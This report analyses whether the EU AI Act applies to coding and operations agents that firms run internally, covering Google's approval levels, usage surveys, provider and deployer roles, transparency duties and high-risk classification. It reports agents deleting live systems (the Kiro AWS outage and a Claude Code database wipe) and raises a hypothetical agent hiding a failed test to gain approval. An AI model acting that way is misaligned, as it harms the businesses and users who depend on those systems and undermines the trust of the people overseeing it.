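# Whether AI regulation covers coding and operations agents used inside firms

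## What are internal coding and operations agents, and why is their legal status unclear?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, with limited human direction. Two kinds have become common inside firms. A coding agent writes, tests and changes software. An operations agent deploys, configures, monitors or repairs running software and the servers and networks underneath it. Often a firm runs these agents on its own systems, and only its engineers see them at work. Writers on AI law call this internal deployment, meaning the use of an AI system only within the organisation that runs it, whether that organisation built or bought the system.

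An internal agent can still affect people outside the firm. If it deletes the wrong database, it can close a web shop or delay a bank's payments. It is hard to tell whether any AI law applies to such an agent, because legislators designed the main ones, especially the European Union's AI Act of 2024, around products that one party supplies to another and the people those products affect.

### From ticket to live system

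A coding agent's work usually starts with a ticket, a short written request in the firm's task-tracking system. For example, a ticket might report that a checkout page rounds discounts wrongly. The agent reads the ticket, searches the firm's code for the part responsible and drafts a plan. It then acts by calling tools, which means issuing text commands that other programs carry out, such as opening a file, replacing lines of code or running tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. Once the tests pass, it submits the change, and in many firms an engineer then reads and approves it. The last step is deployment, which installs the new version on the machines that process customers' orders. An agent with enough access can also deploy the change itself, then check the error logs to see whether the fix worked.

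Engineers call those live machines the production system. A bad change that might waste someone's afternoon on a test copy can stop the business if it is made in production.

Operations agents work on production systems from the start. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's AI Operator, which responds first when an alert goes off. ("SRE" is site reliability engineering, Google's name for the job of keeping services running.) The agent runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how human experts handled similar incidents, and settles on a probable cause. It then tries a remedy, such as steering traffic away from a failing group of servers, and waits for a set period. If the alert has not cleared by then, the agent investigates again and tries something else. When it cannot find a cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it hands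 its notes to an engineer. Google has run it on thousands of incidents.

The damage an agent can do depends largely on its permissions, meaning what its account may read or change. The simplest arrangement is to let the agent use the account of the engineer who started it. Google forbids this because a senior engineer's account may have access to almost everything, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn of "a single errant prompt bringing down global serving infrastructure". Google instead gives agents their own identities and grants them access only when a task needs it.

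Human approval also limits what agents can do. Google grades it on a scale from L0, where people do everything except raise the alert, to L4, where the agent manages a whole incident and adjusts its tactics. The most important step is between L2 and L3. At L2, the agent may carry out a change only after a person has approved the plan, while at L3 it acts alone in well-defined situations. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. A separate layer of software does a dry run of each change before allowing it, and can downgrade an L3 request to L2 if the risk looks high. Engineers can also pause all agent actions at once with a "Red Button".

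This is the company's account of its own design, and few firms have anything like it. At the other end of the range, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes what happened when Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop made it unclear which systems were live and which were duplicates that were safe to delete. While cleaning up, the agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from his hosting company and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". Claude Code has settings that make it ask before it acts, but some programmers loosen them because the questions slow them down.

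Approval also weakens even when nobody turns it off. Google's engineers expect AI to increase the volume of new code at least fourfold. They think people reviewing that much code line by line will end up rubber-stamping it, so they would have people review designs and policies instead. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues relied on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

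### How many firms use them

The highest figure comes from *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, which sells programming tools. It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 people by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 59% used agents at work in April 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. Much of the gap probably exists because JetBrains counted only people who write code, while Stack Overflow also surveyed executives, students and academics.

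Traces of agents in published code give a lower count. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, estimated that between 22% and 29% of them showed signs of a coding agent in February 2026. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) followed, the share of changes attributable to AI rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Both methods miss agents that leave no trace, and neither covers the private code in which most firms keep their business systems.

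Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users work with coding agents, but only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. The survey's more than 30,000 respondents were volunteers, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that heavy users of the site were more likely to see the invitation. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software and so has an interest in the answer, puts the use of agents for IT operations and related work much higher, at 72%. Both figures can be right if Dynatrace is counting organisations, since a firm would count as a user even if only one of its teams had an agent.

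Most of these agents still work under supervision. In the April survey, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems. Use varies by industry. Stack Overflow found that 55% of respondents in financial technology used agents daily, compared with 31% in both banking and retail and 17% in energy. AI developers are well ahead of all these industries. Anthropic, for example, told Nolan in March 2026 that AI generated 70% to 90% of its code.

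### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a cost-tracking service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, stopped working. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, attributed the outage to changes made by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which a service runs. Engineers routinely do this to test copies, but in production it takes the service offline until the rebuild is finished, and this interruption lasted 13 hours.

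The newspaper's sources also said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same access. They said a change of this kind would normally have needed a second person's approval, but this one did not. Amazon employees mentioned another recent incident, involving a different Amazon tool, and a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Employees were also under some pressure to use the tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions that Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80% weekly use.

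Amazon said in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The statement called the claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is over where it happened.

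The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than the headlines did. In its statement, Amazon explains why nothing stopped Kiro from deleting the environment, and does not deny that Kiro deleted it. A person with the same permissions could have typed the same command, and tighter permissions would have stopped either of them. But an engineer who sets out to make a few changes does not usually choose to delete a live service, and Kiro did, if the newspaper's sources are right. The Decoder thinks that adding safeguards only after the incident seems inconsistent with blaming user error. That argument seems weak, because a firm would also add peer review after an ordinary lapse in access control. An internal postmortem might show how Kiro arrived at its plan, but it is not public.

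A similar dispute arose in March 2026 over failures of Amazon's shopping site. Nolan reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in a run of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before the staff meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code caused none of them. Outsiders cannot check either version, so any rule that applies only when AI causes a failure would depend heavily on the firm's own account of what went wrong.

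### A law built for products

The AI Act is based on the EU's product safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and machinery. Under this system, called the New Legislative Framework, a manufacturer must check a product against legal requirements before selling it. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) showed that the first draft of the Act followed this model closely, placing the vast majority of duties on the "provider", roughly the equivalent of the manufacturer. The Act also uses the framework's vocabulary. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), terms such as "placing on the market", "putting into service" and "substantial modification" take their legal meaning from a 2008 decision on the marketing of products.

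Rules tied to a product's sale work well for a toaster. The maker must have done its checks by the time of sale, and an inspector can buy one in a shop afterwards. An agent that a firm builds for itself may never reach a comparable point, and the firm is both its maker and its user. A bought agent does involve a sale, but the seller offers a general tool and the buyer decides what it may access. One firm can use the product to tidy up a test copy and another can use it to reconfigure a payment system, and the seller's documents would not show the difference.

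The legal status of these agents is also unclear because the law focuses on the people an AI system affects. Those people are fairly easy to identify when a system screens job applicants, but an agent that restarts servers makes no decision about anybody and harms people only if the servers fail.

Regulators also have less information about internal systems. Public release exposes a system to outside scrutiny, and companies often fix the problems this reveals. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which deals with the most advanced systems, points out that internal use gives regulators no such signals, and that the duties in current AI rules begin mainly at external release. How far the AI Act departs from that pattern is disputed. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) assembles several legal arguments for treating internal systems as covered, which suggests that the text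 is unclear.

### Four example agents

The answer may well differ from one agent to the next, so here are four invented examples.

- A retailer buys a coding agent from a software company and sets it to work on its web shop and stock system. The agent writes changes and, once the tests pass, deploys them. The retailer has altered nothing in the product except its settings and permissions.
- A bank builds an operations agent for itself on top of a model that it buys from an AI developer. The agent watches the bank's payment systems at night, restarts services that fail and reverses faulty updates. It takes no part in decisions about customers' accounts or loans.
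- The operator of an electricity grid gives an agent write access to its control-room software, meaning that the agent can change the software as well as read it. The agent's job is maintenance: it installs updates and corrects settings. Nobody has asked it to run the grid, but a wrong setting could leave the staff unable to see the state of the network or to switch parts of it on and off.
- An AI developer runs an agent on its own newest model, which it has not released. The agent writes and repairs the code with which the company trains and tests its next models. No outsider can use the model, and few outsiders know what it can do.

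Systems like the fourth are the hardest to study. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internally deployed systems as the ones AI researchers understand least, and predicts that commercial and strategic incentives will lead developers to keep more of them in-house.

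## Does the EU AI Act apply to an agent that never leaves the firm?

A firm in the EU that runs an AI agent only on its own systems is very probably subject to the AI Act. The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them, and the rules for systems cover a provider's "own use". The firm has few duties as a result unless the agent also counts as high-risk, which brings much heavier obligations.

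### Agents as AI systems

The word "agent" does not appear in the Act, so the Act covers an agent only if it meets the general definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). That definition covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The retailer's coding agent seems to meet it easily. The agent works through a ticket without step-by-step instructions, decides what to change based on the ticket and the existing code, and its changes alter a web shop.

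Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* (2026), an article from a security software company, reports that a lawmaker questioned this because the Act's definition concerns systems that produce outputs, whereas agents perform actions. At a hearing months later, the lawmaker was told that the Act does cover agents, but was not told whether an action counts as an output. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because these agents act through text commands, and a command to restart a server is itself an output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also list actions alongside content as a kind of output.

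The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says in its FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate legal category, but that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks), and that a model with an interface is an AI system. The Commission writes "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different things, and it calls its views preliminary. That caution hardly matters for coding and operations agents, since a model needs an interface to deploy or restart anything.

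### When own use brings a firm under the Act

Being an AI system is not enough. The Act applies only if somebody does one of the things listed in Article 2(1), and three entries matter for internal agents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left all three alone:

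- Point (a) covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then does either of those things under its own name or trademark.
- Point (b) covers deployers that are established or located in the EU. A deployer is an organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.
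- Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union".

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines how far each of these applies to a system that its developer keeps in-house. Matteo Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, writes mainly about AI developers, but most of his argument holds for any firm.

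The most direct argument that the Act covers internal agents rests on the term "putting into service". Article 3(11) defines this as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose. The Act does not define "supply", which ordinarily means providing something to someone else. Pistillo addresses this by comparing other EU product laws, in which supplying something amounts to making it available. A firm would then put an agent into service by making it available to its own staff. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish internal from external users, and the supply can be free of charge. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, so a provider that plans to use a system internally has arguably given it an internal purpose. Pistillo considers this a reasonable reading but thinks it unclear how "in the Union"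 will apply. The clearest case is a developer that gives staff in its EU offices access to an internal system.

The European Commission now reads the clause in much the same way. Its transparency guidelines include, as an example of a provider, a company that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service in the EU for its own use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. Still, a firm arguing that internal systems are exempt would have to explain away both the words "own use" and the Commission's example.

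Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as "placing on the market", which means making a system available on the EU market for the first time. The Act ties this to supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, explains commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation extends it to use in a trader's own business. A firm that gives its staff an agent might therefore be placing it on the market. Pistillo doubts this reading, and the doubts seem justified, because it strains the natural meaning of the words and leaves hardly any difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The legislators also wrote "use in the Union" in one definition and "use on the Union market" in the other, which suggests they meant different things. For AI systems, this argument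 is unnecessary if the one from own use succeeds.

Point (b) is simpler because a deployer is just a user, and the definition doesn't limit the kind of use. The system's origin makes no difference. Pistillo's example is a coding agent that a foreign AI developer builds overseas and makes available to staff around the world. Pistillo suggests that the technical staff in the EU who use it could count as deployers. But the European Commission has since said that the company is the deployer, and that employees who act under its instructions and control are not separate deployers. If the staff work for an EU subsidiary that decides how to use the agent, the subsidiary is clearly covered. It is less certain that a foreign company with only a branch office in the EU is itself "located" there.

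Point (c) can reach firms with no EU office. Pistillo imagines a developer that runs a research agent abroad and sends the results to staff in the EU, who use them. An American retailer might be in a similar position if its coding agent runs in Ohio but the code operates a web shop on servers in Frankfurt. The European Commission says, at least for the transparency duties, that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider into scope if its system is not on the market or in service there. That limit would not cover the retailer's use if it deliberately installed the code on the Frankfurt servers.

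The Act is less clear about general-purpose models than about agents as systems. For models, point (a) covers only "placing on the market" and has no equivalent of own use. To bring an in-house model under the Act, a lawyer must either stretch the meaning of "placing on the market" or rely on a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble) about models that a provider builds into its own systems. This mostly affects AI developers, because the retailer and the bank use models that another company already sells.

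### The retailer deploys, the bank also provides

Suppose both firms are in the EU. The retailer bought its coding agent and changed only the settings and permissions, so it is a deployer, and the software company is the provider. The European Commission treats a seller as the provider even when business customers build the product into their existing processes, provided they can do so without modifications or additional components. The retailer is still a deployer if the agent runs on the seller's computers, because authority over a system means responsibility for deciding to use it and for how it is used, and does not require technical control.

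The retailer would still be the deployer if freelancers operated the agent on its behalf and under its control. But the Commission also gives the example of a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency and is not a deployer, because it has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. By the same logic, a retailer that orders a new checkout page from a software house, and lets it choose its own tools, would not be the deployer of the software house's coding agent.

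The retailer could become a provider by modifying the product and putting the result into service under its own name. The Commission gives new training data as an example of a modification. Much of what firms do with agents falls between changing a setting and adding training data, such as writing lengthy standing instructions, connecting the agent to internal databases or adding tools for it to use. The phrase "without the need for modifications or additional components" could be read to mean that a firm which adds enough of its own parts has made a new system, but the Commission does not say how much is enough. A cautious firm would keep a record of what it added and why it still considers itself a deployer.

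An open-source licence probably would not exempt the retailer's agent from the Act either. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under such licences unless they are high-risk, engage in prohibited practices or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. A coding agent that talks with its users and writes explanations for them would normally fall under Article 50.

The bank is a provider because it built its agent itself, even though it bought the underlying model. The Act uses the term "downstream provider" for a firm that integrates an AI model into its own system, whether or not it made the model. The AI developer remains the provider of the model, and the bank is the provider of the agent. The bank is also the deployer, since the European Commission accepts that one company can hold both roles for the same system. Hiring consultants to write the agent would probably make no difference,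 because a firm that has a system developed for it can also be a provider. If a group builds its agents in a separate IT company, that company may be the provider and the bank the deployer.

The definition of a provider may have a gap. A provider must put the system into service "under its own name or trademark", and internal tools often have no brand. The Commission repeats the phrase in its in-house example without explaining what counts as a name. A court would probably not accept that a missing name exempts a firm, because any firm could then avoid being a provider by leaving its agents unnamed.

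The bank's duties as a provider begin when it puts the agent into service. The Act does not cover earlier research and testing, except for tests in real-world conditions.

### Prohibited practices and staff training

The Act often has little practical effect on the agents it covers. In its general FAQ, the European Commission classes most AI systems as minimal-risk, with no additional legal obligations. Three sets of rules can still apply to an agent that is not high-risk: the prohibitions in Article 5, the training duty in Article 4 and the transparency duties in Article 50. None of them limits what an agent may change on a live system.

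Article 5 bans practices including social scoring, harmful manipulation and inferring people's emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons). The bans cover putting a system into service and using it, as well as selling it, so they also apply to agents kept in-house. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), two further bans have applied since 2 December 2026, on child sexual abuse material and on sexual images of real people made without their consent.

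An agent that repairs servers is unlikely to do any of this. For agents in general, the European Commission singles out the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, and notes that complying may require safeguards in an agent's design. Among internal agents, the closest case might be one that hides a failed test to get an engineer's approval. The manipulation ban would apply only if the agent used a manipulative or deceptive technique that seriously impaired someone's decision and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. An agent that deletes the wrong database without deceiving anyone would not meet these conditions.

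Article 4 covers AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly and recognise their risks. It applies to both providers and deployers, so the retailer and the bank both have this duty. It used to require measures to ensure, as far as possible, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for the firm. The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), weakened this duty. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows that firms must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The measures should still suit the staff's experience and the setting in which they use the system. The Commission must publish practical examples.

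For the retailer, this could mean teaching engineers which permissions the agent has and how to check its plan before approving a change. Such training is relevant to the Kiro outage, which Amazon attributed to an engineer having broader permissions than expected. But a firm that trains its engineers well and then gives its agent unrestricted access to production has probably still complied with Article 4.

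### Do employees need to know that they are dealing with AI?

If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission names coding agents among the systems covered. The rule protects employees as well as consumers, because the Commission includes professional users and anyone who instructs an agent.

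Interaction means a two-way exchange. The rule doesn't cover code completion, which suggests the rest of a line as a programmer types, or background systems that communicate only with other software. It also wouldn't cover the bank's agent while it restarts services at night without messaging anyone. Once the agent messages the engineer on duty and can respond to the reply, it is interacting with a person.

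In most internal settings, though, the provider does not have to give notice, because Article 50(1) makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious. Two of the Commission's examples closely fit internal agents. One is code assistance and code review chatbots available only to professional developers, who have no reason to expect a human. The other is an internal assistant, for instance in IT support, for properly trained staff who know they are using AI. The second example gives firms a practical reason to take Article 4 seriously, since the exception would be harder to claim if staff were untrained.

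The exception is narrow. The provider has to show that it applies, and the Commission would limit it to cases with "almost no doubt left" about the nature of the interaction. A programmer who opens a coding agent knows it is an AI, but a colleague who receives a comment on some code may not realise that an agent wrote it, especially if the agent posts through an engineer's own account, which Google forbids for security reasons. The Commission also wants agents to identify themselves to the people instructing them at important steps, such as when they ask for authorisation or report results, but it does not explain how this fits with the exception for developers. Presumably the exception prevails where the use of AI is obvious, but labelling an approval request takes almost no effort and avoids the question.

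When an agent contacts people outside the firm, however, the European Commission expects it to disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. This would apply to an operations agent that writes to a hosting company's support desk, or a coding agent that comments on a public software project. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will deal with outsiders, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The software company is responsible for doing this for the retailer's agent, and the bank is responsible for its own.

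### Does generated code need a mark?

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The European Commission interprets this requirement as excluding source code, although a literal reading of "text" could have covered every file that an agent touches. Marking is meant to help people recognise synthetic content and avoid deception, whereas source code is there for computers to run. The exclusion also covers scripts, database queries, configuration files, "infrastructure-as-code" (files in which engineers describe the servers and networks they want) and comments that form an integral part of the code.

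Agents also write ordinary prose, which a provider can leave unmarked if it is internal business material that meets three conditions. The material must be strictly technical. It must be meant only for a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations. The firm must also not intend to share it outside, and must have safeguards, such as access controls, against foreseeable misuse. An incident report for the bank's own engineers could qualify, but not if the bank also planned to send it to a supplier.

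| What the agent produces | Does the provider have to mark it? |
|---|---|
| Code, scripts, queries and configuration files, including comments within them | No |
| Web requests, browser actions and intermediate reasoning | No |
| Messages that only other software will process | No |
| A technical incident report for a small group of staff | No, if it meets all three conditions |
| A written notice to customers about an outage | Probably yes |

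The marking duty also began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and the bank would answer to one of them for its agent. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, handles enforcement when the same company provides both the system and the model it runs on, as the AI developer in the fourth example does.

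## When does an internal agent count as high-risk in the EU?

Most coding and operations agents that firms run on their own systems are not high-risk under the AI Act. High-risk status depends on the use a provider intends for a system, and the Act does not list writing software or restarting servers as a high-risk use. But in an ordinary software team, an agent is most likely to become high-risk when somebody asks it to assign work to engineers or judge their performance.

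### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6(1) deals with products, such as medical devices and lifts, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk under this provision if it is itself such a product, or if its provider intends it as a safety component of one. The safety law must also require an outside body to assess the product.

Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, describe this list as exhaustive. A use that seems as dangerous as a listed one is therefore not covered unless the Commission adds it to the list. Annex III has no entry for AI research, for example,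 so the AI developer's agent in the fourth example is not high-risk merely because its model is powerful. The grid operator's agent is a harder case because critical infrastructure is on the list.

The guidelines are not binding and may still change. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. The Commission did not appear to have published one by early December. Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a firm that departs from the draft should at least write down why.

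The draft also predates the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendments to the Act, which narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like automation or service efficiency do not count. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if the provider calls it a convenience.

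This rarely matters for internal agents, because the agent must still belong to a regulated product, and web shops and bank payment systems are not such products. The most likely candidate would be an agent that a manufacturer builds into a medical scanner to repair the scanner's software, but that agent would leave the firm with the scanner and so would no longer be internal.

### Who decides what an agent is for?

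Apart from the rule on dangerous failures, both routes depend on the intended purpose that the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft is meant to stop providers from exploiting this by describing their products vaguely. If a provider presents a system as broadly usable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk. This applies particularly when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use.

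A product sold purely for writing and deploying code, like the retailer's agent, is presumably specific enough, but an "AI colleague" advertised for any office task is not, since rating staff is an office task. Many coding agents fall between the two because they run on general-purpose models, so an agent that can read error logs can also read performance reviews.

Paragraph 12 is open to challenge. The Act's definition refers to uses that the provider specifies, and a provider that doesn't mention a use has arguably not specified it. The Commission also distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but then uses foreseeability to help decide what is intended. On the other hand, a provider that advertises a system for every use has little ground to object if a regulator counts high-risk uses as intended. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which came out a month before the draft,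 similarly advises sellers of general-purpose agent platforms either to restrict the intended purpose both in the contract and technically, or to design for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger. A court might reject the Commission's reading, but sellers of coding tools give up so little by excluding high-risk uses that most will probably do it anyway.

When a firm builds an agent for itself, it is the provider and therefore states the agent's purpose. The bank in the second example would have to decide whether its agent is high-risk before putting it into service. A market surveillance authority supervises that assessment but may have little evidence to check it against. An internal tool may have only a design note, a wiki page and the engineers' standing instructions to the model, without the manuals and advertisements that come with a bought product.

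The draft's general principles contain no separate rule for this situation. Read literally, paragraph 12 could make the bank's agent high-risk if it were described only as "an assistant for the engineering department". The bank can avoid this by briefly stating what the agent is for and what staff must not use it for, provided that its other documents are consistent with this. But hardly anyone outside the bank would see that statement, so if it were wrong, an authority would probably find out only after a complaint or an incident.

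### Human approval and linked agents

Whether an agent is high-risk depends only on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use. Firms often assume that an agent is low-risk if a person approves what it does, but the European Commission rejects this in paragraph 70 because human involvement does not change the intended purpose. An agent intended to recommend which engineers to dismiss is therefore high-risk even if a manager makes every final decision. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status.

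Likewise, removing the approval step does not make an agent high-risk, which matters more for the agents in this report. The retailer could let its agent deploy changes straight to the live shop at night with nobody watching, and the agent's classification would stay the same.

Paragraph 75 covers tasks divided among several agents. Suppose one agent summarises each engineer's code changes, another scores the summaries, and a third assigns tickets according to the scores. The European Commission would treat all three as a single system, even though the summarising agent looks harmless on its own, because their joint output influences decisions about individuals. It names "agentic AI systems" as a case where this applies. A component is excluded from the system only if it is genuinely separable, enters service independently and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. An agent that only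 restarts the server on which the other three run would seem to meet these conditions.

### When an agent manages engineers

Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to make decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

Software teams already have the data such a system needs. The task tracker records who closed each ticket and how quickly, and the code repository records who wrote each line. A coding agent reads both as part of its normal work, so a team could easily ask it to assign the tickets too.

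The European Commission's closest example is a law firm's AI system that scores junior lawyers on billing hours, turnaround times, responsiveness to emails and participation in firm activities, then allocates client matters by score. The Commission considers this high-risk because the allocation affects present working conditions and long-term careers. People who get complex, visible assignments tend to advance, while those who get repetitive ones may not, and this also applies to engineers who are assigned tickets.

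Allocation is outside point 4(b) if it relies only on objective criteria tied to the job, such as availability or a required qualification. Applied to a software team, the Commission's criteria would probably give these results:

| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assigns a ticket to whoever is on duty | No |
| Assigns certain changes only to engineers with a required certificate | No |
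| Gives the most important tickets to the engineers who closed earlier ones fastest | Yes |
| Sends managers a monthly ranking of engineers by output or number of bugs | Yes |
| Warns an engineer, and nobody else, that a change may break something | No |
| Watches staff accounts solely to protect the company's systems | No |

The bank's operations agent could start allocating work based on people's behaviour without anyone noticing. If a payment service fails at three in the morning and the agent calls the engineer on the rota, it is following a neutral rule. But if it learns who usually answers fastest and calls that person instead, it is allocating work by responsiveness, which the Commission counts as a behavioural indicator. Whether the bank intended this would depend on how its documents describe the way the agent chooses whom to call.

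Some common practices are hard to classify. For example, many teams assign a bug to the engineer who last edited the faulty file. That edit is literally past behaviour, but it has more to do with knowledge of the code than with personal traits, so assigning bugs this way is probably not high-risk if nothing else affects the choice.

Code review agents are harder to exclude. The European Commission would leave out a system that monitors workers to support them, provided that it flags issues only to the worker and not to the employer or anyone else in the organisation. Review comments are often visible to the whole team, including its manager, so a strict reading of that condition could bring routine code review under point 4(b).

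A better test is whether the agent is meant to assess the code or the person who wrote it. The Commission reasons similarly about a courier company whose AI system tracks parcels and alerts the employee in charge when one goes astray. It treats any monitoring of staff as incidental and the system as not high-risk. A code review agent resembles the parcel tracker unless a manager has it count each engineer's mistakes for the annual appraisal.

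### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a system that falls within Annex III if it meets at least one of four conditions. The examples here are the Commission's own, from recruitment and staff management:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sending job applicants a confirmation that their application has arrived.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. It might polish the wording of a promotion report after the manager has settled the outcome.
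- It looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, for instance by auditing anonymised hiring records for bias, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares material for an assessment that people then make, such as a monthly report compiled from attendance records that staff entered themselves.

The European Commission wants these conditions read narrowly, and a provider cannot rely on a general argument that its system is harmless. Human involvement can help show that a task is preparatory, but it does not exempt the system by itself.

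The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, so they are less useful to software teams than they look. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, and the Commission lists performance at work as an example of what such an evaluation covers. An agent that rates engineers, or scores them to allocate tickets, is therefore profiling them.

A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before the system enters service, and authorities can ask to see that reasoning. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, a process the European Union simplified in July.

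### When a buyer changes the purpose

An agent can become high-risk after a firm buys it. Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes an AI system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, or substantially modifies one.

Suppose the seller of the retailer's coding agent has clearly excluded personnel decisions from its intended uses, but an engineering manager adds a standing instruction to rank the team by code quality before bonuses are due. The retailer has probably become the provider of a high-risk AI system, even though nobody wrote any code and the legal department may never learn of the instruction.

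The seller then stops being the provider of that system. Normally, it would still have to give the retailer technical documentation, explain known failure modes and provide access for testing. But the EU's amended Article 25(2) exempts a seller from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The retailer would then have to prove, without the seller's documents, that the agent complies. That may be close to impossible for a product whose inner workings it has never seen.

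Together with paragraph 12, this gives sellers two reasons to exclude high-risk uses. The exclusion keeps their product out of the high-risk category and makes any customer who ignores it responsible for the consequences. If the seller had excluded no uses and advertised the agent for all kinds of work, the product might have been high-risk from the start, and the retailer would have only a deployer's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may say how much a customer has to change before it becomes the provider.

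### The tool and the product it builds

A coding agent does not take on the classification of the software it writes. If the retailer's agent writes a program that screens job applicants, the program is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers recruitment, but the agent does not become high-risk by writing it, because its own purpose is still to write software.

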